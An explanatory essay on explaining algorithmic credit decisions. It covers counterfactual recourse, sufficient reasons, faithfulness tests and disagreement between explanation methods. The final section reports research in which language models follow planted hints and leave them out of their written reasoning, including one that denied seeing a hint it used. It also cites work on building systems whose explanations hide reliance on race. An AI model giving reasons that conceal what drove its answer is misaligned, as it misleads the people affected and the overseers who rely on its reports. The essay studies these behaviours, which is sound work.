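Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how common this is. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear model, on HELOC, a public dataset about home-equity credit. Of the applicants the model refused, 22.2% had no recourse, 41.0% could pass by changing one factor, and 36.8% had to change two or more. These are best-case figures because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for anyone. They then wrote refusal notices listing the four factors with the largest SHAP values. In 77.3% of these notices, changing any one of the four factors alone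 would not have been enough to pass. Many applicants had no single factor that would have been enough, but even among those who did, only a little over half received a notice that named one.

Changing one factor can also change another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe an applicant with a salary of \$75,000 and \$25,000 in the bank. The lender approves people when

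$$\text{salary} + 5\times\text{balance} \ge 225{,}000.$$

The applicant earns \$75,000 and has a balance of \$25,000. The score is salary plus five times the balance, so the applicant scores 200,000, which is 25,000 short of the threshold. A standard counterfactual, which changes one factor and holds everything else fixed, would recommend a salary of \$100,000 or a balance of \$30,000. But if people where the applicant lives save 30% of what they earn, a raise of \$10,000 also adds \$3,000 to the balance, and 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 makes up the missing 25,000. The \$25,000 raise in the standard counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

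A counterfactual can also leave out something the person needs to keep unchanged. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that someone who changes jobs to earn more resets their length of employment, which may also affect the decision. Suppose Ana moves to a cheaper flat to pay off her debts. Her points for debt rise to 65, but her points for residence fall from 35 to 5 because her address is new, and her total is 170. The advice about debt was correct as long as she didn't move, but nobody had told her that her address counted.

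Wachter and colleagues deliberately did not use a causal model. Such models are hard to build, and they seem unnecessary for one important purpose, finding mistakes in a file. If the lender has recorded a late payment that never happened, correcting the record doesn't change Ana's debts or her address. Assuming that everything else stays the same is therefore reasonable for corrections, but it is often wrong for actions.

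It is also difficult to judge how hard a change would be, because a change that is easy for one person may be very hard for another. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important factors, but a counterfactual that doesn't suit them may be worse than such a list. In one experiment it cites, people benefited more from ruling out certain changes than from ranking the factors. Barocas and colleagues see a dilemma, because the lender would have to know about Ana's health, family and plans to give her really good advice, and most people wouldn't want a lender to know all that.

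### How long the advice lasts

The nearest counterfactual brings Ana to exactly 200 points, so she could fail again if the lender changes its points table slightly while she is paying off her debts. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested how often counterfactuals fail after a model changes. They trained neural networks on four datasets, including HELOC, and generated counterfactuals for the cases the networks rejected. They then tried the same counterfactuals on 200 altered versions of each network, some retrained on a resampled dataset or from a new random starting point, and others with slightly shifted parameters.

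After the networks were altered, counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked 52% of the time on the HELOC dataset and 68% on the dataset where they did best. Yet the altered networks were very similar to the originals, and even retraining on resampled data, which had the largest effect, changed fewer than 5% of predictions on average. The nearest counterfactual lies right beside the line between refusal and approval, so a small shift in that line can turn it back into a refusal.

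Methods designed to withstand such changes did much better. One of them, RobX, reached almost 100% on every dataset, but on HELOC its recommendations required changes two to three times as large. Ana's lender could likewise tell her to aim for 220 points rather than 200. She would be safer, but she might pay off more debt than she needed to.

Advice can also stop working because the world changes while the model stays the same. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) added simulated trends, such as fluctuating incomes, to a loan dataset. Methods that ignored time gave advice that worked in 78% to 92% of cases at the start of the test, but in only 7% to 39% fifty time steps later. Advice from a method that forecast the trends still worked in 72% of cases by then, though its results varied widely between runs. The size of these drops depends on the trends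 the researchers chose. Banks have records of real applicants who reapplied, but rarely publish them, so outsiders can't tell how often real advice fails.

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, object that existing methods treat the returning applicant as the same except for one change. But the lender is making a second decision, and the applicant's unrecorded circumstances may have changed too.

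Sometimes advice stops working because many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. The model favours applicants who have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A rejected applicant could get a degree or become more active. A degree teaches programming, so it should remain a good sign however many people get one. But free tools can post to GitHub automatically every day. If many applicants use them, activity there will stop indicating skill, and the company's next model won't count it in an applicant's favour. König and colleagues prove that advice can undermine itself like this when it targets things that merely go along with being qualified, and they recommend advising people only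 on things that make them better qualified. By that standard, Ana's lender could safely tell people to reduce their debts, but it shouldn't tell them to keep an old address just to gain points.

When places are limited, giving many applicants good advice also increases the competition. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon and Radanović, 2025) therefore proposes recommendations meant to remain valid for a set period even as other applicants improve.

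Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy, in which the law would treat a counterfactual as a promise. If Ana made the changes described in the letter, the lender would have to approve her even if its model had since changed. This would protect her well and give lenders a reason to be careful about what they recommend. It would also make them lend to some people they now had good reason to think wouldn't repay, so a time limit would probably be sensible.

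### Sufficient reasons

A counterfactual shows what would undo a refusal, while a sufficient reason shows what was enough to produce it. In symbols, a set of factors $S$ is a sufficient reason for the decision on $x$ if

$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } z \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S,$$

and if this stops being true when one removes any factor from $S$. For Ana, $S$ is her payment record, debt and credit history.

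An abstract example in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) works well as a loan rule. Suppose a lender refuses people who have no guarantor and who also have either a low income or both high debt and a short credit history. One applicant has all four problems. To find a sufficient reason, a program can start with all four facts and try to drop them one at a time:

1. Without low income, the other three facts still guarantee a refusal, so the program drops it.
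2. Without high debt, someone with a good income and little debt could pass, so the program keeps it.
3. Without the short history, someone with a good income and a long history could pass, so the program keeps it.
4. Without the missing guarantor, someone with a guarantor could pass, so the program keeps it.

The remaining facts (no guarantor, high debt and a short history) are one sufficient reason for the decision. If the program had tried to drop high debt first, it would have ended with the only other sufficient reason, which is no guarantor and low income. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) shows that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and some have a very large number.

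Each step is quick for a decision tree, because the program only has to check whether any branch that ends in approval fits the facts it has kept. For models in general, *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard. Researchers have still found sufficient reasons for small neural networks by using a logical formula that gives the same answers as the network. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) does this for a network that distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. An example in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) has a sufficient reason of 3 pixels out of 256. The other 253 could have any values without changing the result, which is a good reason to worry about that classifier.

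The applicant without a guarantor has three minimal ways to pass: find a guarantor, both raise income and reduce debt, or both raise income and build up a longer history. Each removes both sufficient reasons for the refusal. Any change that reverses a refusal must remove all of its sufficient reasons, because the refusal stands as long as one of them still holds.

A full list of sufficient reasons can also expose discrimination that a single counterfactual would miss. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* describes an applicant, Scott, whose decision has four sufficient reasons, each of which includes a protected characteristic. Scott's other characteristics were therefore not enough to settle the decision, so changing only the protected ones could have reversed it. For another applicant, Robin, two of the five sufficient reasons include no protected characteristic, so changing only protected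 characteristics would not have altered the decision.

### The "but for" test

Lawyers make a similar comparison when they use the "but for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. A counterfactual explanation applies this test to a decision. Ana would have got the loan but for her level of debt, and the same is true of her payment record and her credit history.

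The test gives strange results when either of two things would have been enough to cause the outcome. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, the test implies that neither fire caused the damage. Many courts make an exception for such cases. The same problem can arise when an applicant with both a thin file and high debt is refused, as the earlier AND and OR rules show.

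| | AND rule | OR rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient reasons | One: thin file together with high debt | Two: thin file; high debt |
| "But for" causes | Thin file and high debt | None |
| Smallest change that gets the loan | Fix either one | Fix both |

Unlike Shapley values, sufficient reasons and counterfactuals distinguish the two rules. In the case Arunkumar described, the "but for" test implies that neither the family's assets nor its home caused the refusal, and it would be absurd to tell the family that.

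*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) defines a necessary reason in a way that handles this better. Under the OR rule, the necessary reason is the whole statement "thin file or high debt". The refusal depended on that statement being true, but not on either half in particular.

This can matter a great deal in a discrimination case. An employer's system might reject anyone without a certificate and also anyone from a particular ethnic group. An applicant from that group who has no certificate would have been rejected whatever their ethnicity, so the "but for" test clears the employer of rejecting them because of it. A list of sufficient reasons would include ethnicity by itself. Counterfactuals are better for advice, but sufficient reasons are better for finding everything that counted against someone. Their practical weakness is that they don't give amounts.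 Ana would learn which three factors led to her rejection but not that she was 20 points short.

### Explaining without opening the system

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals avoid the problem of explaining a model with millions of parameters. They are right that Ana doesn't need to follow any of the arithmetic, but the lender still needs full use of the model to search for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues ran their searches with ADAM, an algorithm that engineers normally use to train networks and that relies on the model's internal slopes. Other methods only need to run the model many times.

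An applicant who is told one change that would get them approved may draw the wrong conclusions about other changes. Barocas and colleagues warn that people seldom hit a target exactly, so the advice is safe only if going past the target never hurts. Their example is a model that scores people with two to four years in a job above people with five or more. They thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn to reward a lower income, or that anyone would allow it to. But a model that Cheon and colleagues later trained on public credit data did reward a lower income for some people. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 would have passed only by earning at least 581 less. Another was using 99% of their available credit, and would have passed by reducing this to 66% but not to 55%. These examples show that a true counterfactual can be dangerous if nobody describes the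 outcomes of similar changes, although they don't come from models that a lender had checked and put to use.

Lenders also decide what interest rate to charge, not just whether to approve a loan. An applicant might learn how to qualify for a loan without realising that it would have a high interest rate, and that qualifying for a cheaper one would require quite different changes. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender chooses which outcome to explain, and could choose the one that earns it the most.

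One answer is to give people several counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes themselves. That would help Ana a lot, but if she can try enough changes, she can work out the whole points table. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist anything that gives away their models. Companies can keep a model secret by giving very few counterfactuals, but then they have more power over which ones people see.

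### Good advice after a bad decision

Ana's lender could truthfully tell her that 20 more points for debt would get her the loan. That would still be true if the lender had wrongly recorded a late payment and her payment record should have earned her 100 points. It would also be true of the system's rule if a clerk had applied the cut-off for large loans to her small one. In both cases, she would be paying off debts to get a loan she was already entitled to.

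The rule itself may also be at fault. Suppose another lender gives Ana 210 points and then takes off 30 because of her postcode. She can still pass by reducing her debt, and a program that looks for the easiest change will recommend that, since paying off a debt is easier than moving house. Barocas and colleagues worry that choosing whatever is easiest to change can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on something the person can't change, and leave them believing that they controlled the result. They note that a lender's principal reasons serve a different purpose, because an applicant may deserve to know what counted against her even if she can do nothing about it.

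To contest the refusal, Ana would do better to choose the comparison herself, by asking the lender to rerun her file with a different postcode. If the result is an approval, she will know that her postcode changed the decision, but she will still have to argue that it shouldn't have.

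## Whether an explanation is true to the system

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the system computed. Ana could ask her lender to rerun her file with a different postcode, but she would have to trust that the lender used the same system that refused her and reported the result honestly. When the system is complex, a separate program produces the explanation, so even an honest lender may not know whether it is right.

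Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes faithfulness as a matter of what the model does, rather than what a human would do with the same input. An explanation is plausible if it fits what a sensible person would expect. A letter that attributed Ana's refusal to unstable employment would be plausible but false. A true account of the pneumonia model would seem absurd to any doctor, because the model rated patients with asthma as safer, and doctors needed to hear it for that reason.

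Stability and simplicity don't guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the system. A method is stable if it explains similar cases similarly, so a lender that writes "insufficient income" to everyone is perfectly stable, even if that reason is often false. A faithful method sometimes has to explain similar cases differently, because six years at an address may earn more points than five years and eleven months. But different explanations are a bad sign when the case and the settings are identical. When SHAP gave one analyst two different lists of important factors for the same applicant, at least one list had to be inaccurate. A one-line letter is easy to read whether or not it is true, and if a model uses 300 factors, the letter must leave most of them out.

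### Deleting factors and watching the score

The most common test removes the factors that an explanation ranks highest from the person's record and runs the model again. If those factors really drove the decision, the model's support for it should fall sharply. Testers also do the reverse and keep only the top factors, in which case the support should barely change. Let $s(x)$ be the model's support for its decision on record $x$, and $R$ the factors that the explanation names. With $x^{\setminus R}$ for the record without those factors and $x^{R}$ for the record with nothing else,

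$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x^{R}).$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the factors are sufficient.)

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose an applicant has a thin file and high debt, and the refusal letter names only the thin file. Under the AND rule, deleting the thin file produces an approval, so the letter passes the deletion test. Keeping the thin file and deleting the debt also produces an approval, so the letter fails the keep-only test. Under the OR rule, the model refuses the applicant in both cases, so the letter fails the deletion test and passes the keep-only test.

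The tester also has to choose what replaces a deleted factor, because a scorecard needs a value for every factor. If the tester replaces Ana's points with the averages of people who just passed, changing her credit history adds 20 points and changing her payment record adds 5. With the averages of all applicants, changing her credit history adds 18 points and changing her payment record adds 25. Which explanation passes therefore depends on the replacement values, and a method that uses the same values as the test clearly has an advantage. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that this is a general problem, since the ranking of explanation methods in deletion tests is highly sensitive to what replaces the deleted input.

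The altered record may also be unlike any real applicant's, so a big change in the score may show only that the model handles unusual inputs badly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this with two conditions in its definition of faithfulness. The explanation must predict the effects of a chosen set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in that way. Most lenders' models would probably fail the second condition because they weren't trained on records with missing factors.

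### Retraining, randomising and planting a rule

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test, "Remove and Retrain", that avoids giving a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. The tester deletes the top-ranked factors from everyone's data and trains a new model on what remains. If the new model is much less accurate, the deleted factors contained information that the remaining ones couldn't supply.

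But this tests a different model from the one that made the decision. Suppose the lender deletes credit history, and the new model learns nearly the same thing from age. Its accuracy hardly falls, so credit history looks unimportant, even though it lowered Ana's score by 20 points compared with applicants who just passed. A factor may therefore fail this test only because it has a good substitute.

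Another test checks whether explanations depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a neural network. They reran the methods after replacing the network's trained parameters with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned. They also tested networks trained on images with shuffled labels. Some popular methods highlighted nearly the same parts of the image despite these changes. Such highlights can't explain what the network learned, though they can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects.

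This test is good at eliminating bad methods, but passing it means little, because an explanation can change and still be wrong. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used SHAP to explain a breast cancer classifier that was 96% accurate, and then the same classifier trained on random labels. The two sets of explanations were hard to distinguish, so a patient who received one would have struggled to tell whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

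Testers can also plant a rule in a model, so that they know in advance what a correct explanation should show. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added misleading signals to training data and verified that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether attributions, concept-based explanations and rankings of training examples would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for, and concluded that such explanations may be ineffective. This matters for auditors, who usually don't know in advance which misleading signal a model has picked up.

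*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests explanation methods on text in which neither particular words nor their positions indicate the right answer, so if a method keeps favouring certain positions, the bias comes from the method itself.

Of these tests, planted rules give the best evidence, because the tester doesn't need to assume that another measure is correct. But planted rules tend to be simple, and a method that finds one may still fail on a credit model with hundreds of related factors.

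### What a list of factors claims

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight ways of measuring faithfulness. It proves that any two of the measures comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Infidelity treats attributions as predictions. The tester changes the factors by random amounts $I$, uses the attributions $\phi$ to predict the effect on the score, and averages the squared error:

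$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Suppose the tester takes one point off Ana's payment record and her total falls by one. LIME's slope of 1 predicts this exactly. Her Shapley value for payment record is −5 compared with those who just passed. If someone treats that value as a slope, it wrongly predicts that her total will rise by five. It is still correct as a share of the 22-point gap between Ana and that group, which is what it is meant to be.

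Shanklin and colleagues conclude that everyone agrees an explanation must be accurate about the model, but that a list of factors can be read as different claims about the model. It may mean that the decision depended on these factors, that they were enough to produce it, or that they had the largest shares of the score. Whoever chooses a test has to decide which of these claims to check and justify that decision by the purpose of the explanation.

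Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons given in refusal letters. It uses Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved profile and names the factors with the largest values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

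Whether that letter is faithful depends on what "principal reasons" means. Shanklin and colleagues don't think lenders should simply rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, because under the OR rule neither factor would get any credit. They think a reference profile close to the cut-off suits the letter's purpose better, since Ana wants to know what separated her from an approval.

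### How often explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

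They then compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which has seven factors about criminal defendants. When they explained a neural network trained on it, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked a defendant's factors in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed more on which factors belonged in the top five, but this isn't very reassuring, because any two lists of five from seven factors must share at least three. Agreement was generally worse on a German credit dataset with twenty factors.

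Agreement between methods was even lower for news articles, where every word is a factor. Among the top eleven words, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions, but two methods that score individual pixels had almost no correlation. A lender therefore can't run whichever method is convenient and assume that the others would have named the same factors. Low agreement doesn't prove that any particular method is unfaithful, since one may measure a slope and another a share of a gap, and both can be correct.

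Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. When the study's version of SHAP was an option, people chose it about two-thirds of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Most of the rest were that LIME or SHAP suited data in tables. Hardly any of these reasons are evidence that the explanation matched the model, and choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible.

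Fourteen of the practitioners in the study had encountered disagreements between explanations at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness or something similar. The study's widely quoted finding that 86% of practitioners lack a sound way to resolve disagreements is based on these fourteen people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

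### A trial of commercial tools

The best evidence about credit comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford. Technology companies ran their own explanation tools on the same credit models, which the researchers had trained on real American credit records from 2009 to 2017. The researchers took 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%, treated them as refused, and asked for the four factors that had most driven each refusal. Five companies completed this task, and the researchers added four open-source versions.

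They had no list of correct answers, so they used two tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely resembled the refused person on the four factors. If those factors drove the refusal, the model should have refused these applicants too. In the second, they improved the four factors where possible and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. In both tests, they compared the factors the tools had chosen with four picked at random.

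| Method | Neighbours approved, complex models | Change in predicted risk, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, counting only factors that raised the risk | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random factors | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

The figures are averages, and the changes are in percentage points. On the complex models, the four tools in the first row clearly beat random choice, while LIME barely did. LIME did much better on logistic regression, probably because it relies on linear approximations, and it had the larger effect on predicted risk there.

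Part of the difference came from whether a tool took account of a factor's sign, meaning whether the factor had hurt or helped the applicant. Two other SHAP tools ignored signs and ranked factors only by size, and with one of them the model approved 24% of neighbours. Compared with people who just passed, Ana gained more from her long residence than she lost on her debt or her payment record, so a tool that ignored signs would list residence as the second most important reason for refusing her. Two of the three LIME versions also ignored signs, so the table isn't a pure comparison of SHAP with LIME.

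These results look better for SHAP than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, who found that it did little better than guessing at how the score would respond to a modest change in one factor. The neighbour test instead concerns what separates refused applicants from other people, which is much closer to what Shapley values measure. In the FinRegLab study, changing the applicant's own factors had small effects even with the best tools. Improving all four factors led to approval in at most 15% of cases on the complex models.

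The neighbour test can also pass a factor because it is correlated with one that mattered more, since people who resemble each other on four factors tend to resemble each other on related ones. The researchers therefore repeated the second test, replacing the four factors each tool had named with the ones most closely correlated with them. On the complex models, the factors named by the better SHAP tools always had a larger effect than the replacements, but those named by LIME did so only a little over half the time.

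The better tools still listed different factors. On the complex models, two of them had an average of 1.8 factors out of four in common, which rose to about 2.3 when the researchers grouped factors containing the same kind of information. For example, one tool might list a borrower's 30-day mortgage arrears and another the 60-day arrears, which a letter could reasonably combine. LIME versions had only 0.3 factors out of four in common.

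The companies also had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, which was much harder. For the complex neural network, the most successful tool got 73% of applicants approved, but only by changing an average of 538 factors per applicant. A tool can therefore be fairly good at identifying what drove a refusal but unable to give usable advice.

No lender had refined these models for actual use, and the companies couldn't see what many of the factors meant. The study also didn't test the final step of turning factors into the wording of a letter. But it shows that a lender can test its explanations without knowing the correct answers, so it is hard for a lender to justify never having tried.

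### Whether explanations are equally good for everyone

Explanations can be good on average but much worse for one group of people. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) looks for this with pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he". If a method's explanations are less faithful to the system for one gender, people might rely on wrong outputs about that group. The paper also considers whether one group's explanations are more complicated or change more when the input changes slightly.

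Explanations can be less faithful for some groups even if the program that writes them doesn't use group membership. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined explanations written by language models. Some groups received less faithful ones because the models made mistakes about particular factor values that were more common in those groups. Suppose a program often misdescribes very short credit histories. Young people and recent immigrants would receive more false letters, even though the program didn't use age or origin. By contrast, which factors the text covered and how positive it sounded depended mainly on whether the program was told of a protected characteristic, and which one.

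*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found differences in how language models justify decisions about different groups, but it used a proxy that can't directly measure whether those justifications were faithful.

Equal explanations aren't necessarily faithful, though. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call explanations fair if people with the same relevant factors get the same distribution of explanations whatever their protected group. In symbols, where $E$ is the explanation, $X_{\text{rel}}$ the relevant factors and $A$ the group,

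$$P(E\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\ A=a)=P(E\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\ A=b).$$

In the paper's example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in their group, but penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Faithful explanations would differ and so reveal the bias. A method that gave both applicants the same explanation would hide the bias and still satisfy the measure's equation. Anyone who uses this measure needs to check faithfulness separately for each group.

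### When the lender chooses the explanation

All these tests are harder to rely on if the lender wants a particular result. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can build a system that relies on a factor such as race while its post hoc explanations hide this. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* proposes ways for auditors to detect and defend against such manipulation, but these can help only if someone audits the system.

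Bordt and colleagues argue that a lender can, without cheating, give an explanation that is hard to challenge. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, where the giver and receiver of the explanation have opposing interests. A refused applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender, so the lender has a reason to prefer one that makes this difficult. It can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and the model itself, and there is often no single correct choice.

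The same decision can have many different explanations. In the German credit dataset, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on which model had made it. A lender could honestly prefer either model, so an examiner would struggle to show that the lender had chosen one for its explanations.

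Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the lender's system doesn't need the lender's explanations. If Ana's ombudsman suspects that postcode matters, they can change the postcode and see whether the decision changes, or compare how the lender treats different groups. The examiner should design these tests, because the lender has no interest in choosing ones that expose discrimination. Testing the lender's explanations wouldn't show which of several reasonable ones was correct, even with full access to the code and training data.

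This is a convincing reason not to treat a lender's explanation as proof in a dispute. But the explanation may still be useful to Ana, who can't run the system and may need some account of the refusal before she can persuade someone else to run it. Choosing which true statements to give is also different from making a false one. "With 20 more points for debt, you would have got the loan" is a definite claim that an examiner can check by running the system once. If it is false, Ana has strong evidence against the lender. Even if it is true, she knows the lender may have left out something less convenient.

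A regulator could reduce the lender's freedom by fixing the method and the reference group in advance. The American rules of 1982 partly do this, but they allow two reference groups, which can lead to very different reasons. Even a strict rule would leave the lender free to choose its model, so Bordt and colleagues say that anyone unwilling to allow the lender discretion should forbid complex models and require readable ones.

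### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a simple explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected usually can't tell whether theirs is one of them. A readable model avoids this problem because people can see the actual calculation that made the decision.

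Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. She says the difference is often insignificant for data in tables with meaningful factors, once people have prepared the data well. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than 100 pieces of information. She suggests forbidding complex models for some high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well.

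Krishna and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that a simple model can be about as accurate as complex ones, although they weren't designed to test this. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression was 84% accurate, the same as a neural network and slightly better than two methods that combine many decision trees. On the German credit data, it was 74% accurate, against 75% for the best complex model and 69% for the worst. The credit test included only 200 people, so a difference of one percentage point is two people.

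In the pneumonia project, logistic regression did clearly worse than the neural network, but the later readable model largely closed the gap. The loss of accuracy therefore depends a good deal on which readable model people try and how much work they put into it, as Rudin acknowledges. A lender with hundreds of factors and millions of customers might also find a difference too small to show up in 200 cases, and even a small loss of accuracy could lead it to refuse many people who would have repaid. Blattner and colleagues didn't evaluate the merits of readable models, so their study doesn't settle how much accuracy a lender would lose by using one.

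The case is weaker for images and long texts, which have no short list of meaningful factors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an attempt to build readability into language models from the start, but a reader still needs an attribution to see what mattered, and someone has to test that attribution.

Readable models also leave the lender some discretion. In the FinRegLab study, the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of only 2.4 out of four factors even for the logistic regression, which had relatively few factors. Ana's scorecard is simpler still, but the lender can put either payment record or credit history first by choosing a different reference group. If the lender published the points table, though, she could check either letter against it and find the reason the lender had left out.

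## When a language model gives its own reasons

Ana could check her lender's letter against a published points table because the table produced the decision. Suppose another lender gives her file to a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and asks it for a decision and an explanation. The model produces both in the same way, one small piece of text at a time, each depending on the text so far. It can write the explanation without looking up what caused the decision, so the reasons would read just as well whether or not they were true.

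### Before the answer, after it, or about another model

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, and researchers test whether it does by cutting the reasoning short or putting mistakes in it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Lanham and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

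A rationale that comes after the answer can't have caused it. The rationale may still be correct, but a model can write one without having decided anything. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* gave five models scenarios that already contained the decision, such as a refusal of credit, and asked only for an explanation. It then asked them to justify the opposite decision about the same person. Apart from four technical errors, the models returned a text every time.

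A language model can also put another program's result into words. Ana's first lender could calculate her attribution from the scorecard (−5, −10, −20 and +13, compared with people who just passed) and have a language model turn it into a letter. This is much easier to check, because anyone with the four numbers can compare them with the letter. The model can still misstate them, as the earlier findings on misdescribed factor values show. The letter may also be wrong because it accurately repeats a wrong attribution.

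### Planting a hint

When a language model makes the decision itself, there are no such numbers to compare its reasons with. Researchers get around this by planting a cause they know about. Young's version of this hint test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it.
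3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question, but switches to B when the prompt says a professor favours B. If its explanation mentions only chemistry, it leaves out the reason for the switch.

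Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using models that are now long out of date. They found that features such as a suggested answer could change a model's output without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

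Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 40% to 90%, and the overall rate was 70%. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 75% of hints, almost twice the earlier figure. Young thinks the increase is likely due to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of disclosure. A second way of grading the same answers raised the overall rate to 83%. It would be unwise to rely on any one of these percentages, but by all of them, the models left many switched answers unexplained.

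Models disclosed 79% of hints that came from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 36% of hints that claimed the model had given the same answer before. The lower figure is worrying for credit decisions, because an applicant's file may well contain an earlier refusal, which a model could follow without disclosing it.

Applicants usually see the final answer but not the reasoning before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the answer suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to that hint.

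| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
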